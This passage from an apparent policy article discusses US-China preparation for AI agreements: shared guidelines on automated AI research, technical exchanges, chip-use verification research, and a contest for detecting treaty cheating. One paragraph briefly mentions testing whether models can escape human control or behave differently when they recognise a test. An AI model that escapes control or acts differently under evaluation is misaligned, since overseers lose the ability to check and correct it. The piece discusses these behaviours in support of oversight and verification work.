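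Governments can do some of the preparation before they trust each other, and joint guidelines are probably the easiest place to start. IFP suggests that the United States and China use the new dialogue to compare rules for automated AI research, such as how much human oversight it needs and what level of risk should trigger a response. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent when they signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Agreeing to guidelines is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that planned to defect would give up almost nothing by agreeing. But the two governments could use the guidelines to settle definitions that their negotiators would otherwise have to work out in a crisis.

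Technical exchanges are also possible without a treaty. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested comparing methods for testing whether models can escape human control and for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the countries first share limited or already public information about incidents, then share more over time.

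Research on verification is more urgent because it takes longest. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical methods for verifying how others use AI chips. Equipment is one obstacle, since a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP wants a consortium of government, companies and charities to provide shared equipment and then build a data centre in which every monitoring method runs together. For comparison, RAND estimates that a small data centre able to protect AI models from theft by foreign states would cost $37–50 million. The companies spend far more than these sums on AI.

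IFP's most useful proposal may be a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken theirs. The contest could begin to measure the chance of detection, which has so far been a guess. If inspectors caught 12 of 20 mock violations in time, the true rate would probably lie between 36 and 81 per cent, enough to deter cheating with Gan's payoffs. However, this rate would apply only to cheating on declared chips. The clusters would draw less than a megawatt each, and the contest could not show how well inspectors would find a secret data centre.

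Intelligence agencies could look for secret data centres without the other country's consent, using satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. IFP adds that governments would probably have to rely on these methods if they needed an agreement before the verification technology was ready. Such monitoring can begin without trust, but it does little to build it because a government may be unwilling to show a rival the evidence behind an accusation.

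Governments may also distrust verification equipment built by the other side. IFP concedes that American involvement might make other governments trust the equipment less, but considers speed more important than international support. This choice could save time at first but cause delays later, since China has no reason to install monitors it suspects would be used to spy on it. The designers could publish the plans and invite Chinese engineers to attack the prototypes, though this would also show a future cheater where the weaknesses are.

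IFP's model for government research is Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests. It began in 1959, and its first satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the test ban treaty took effect. The research had to begin four years before the treaty, even though a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a prohibited experiment on an AI chip.
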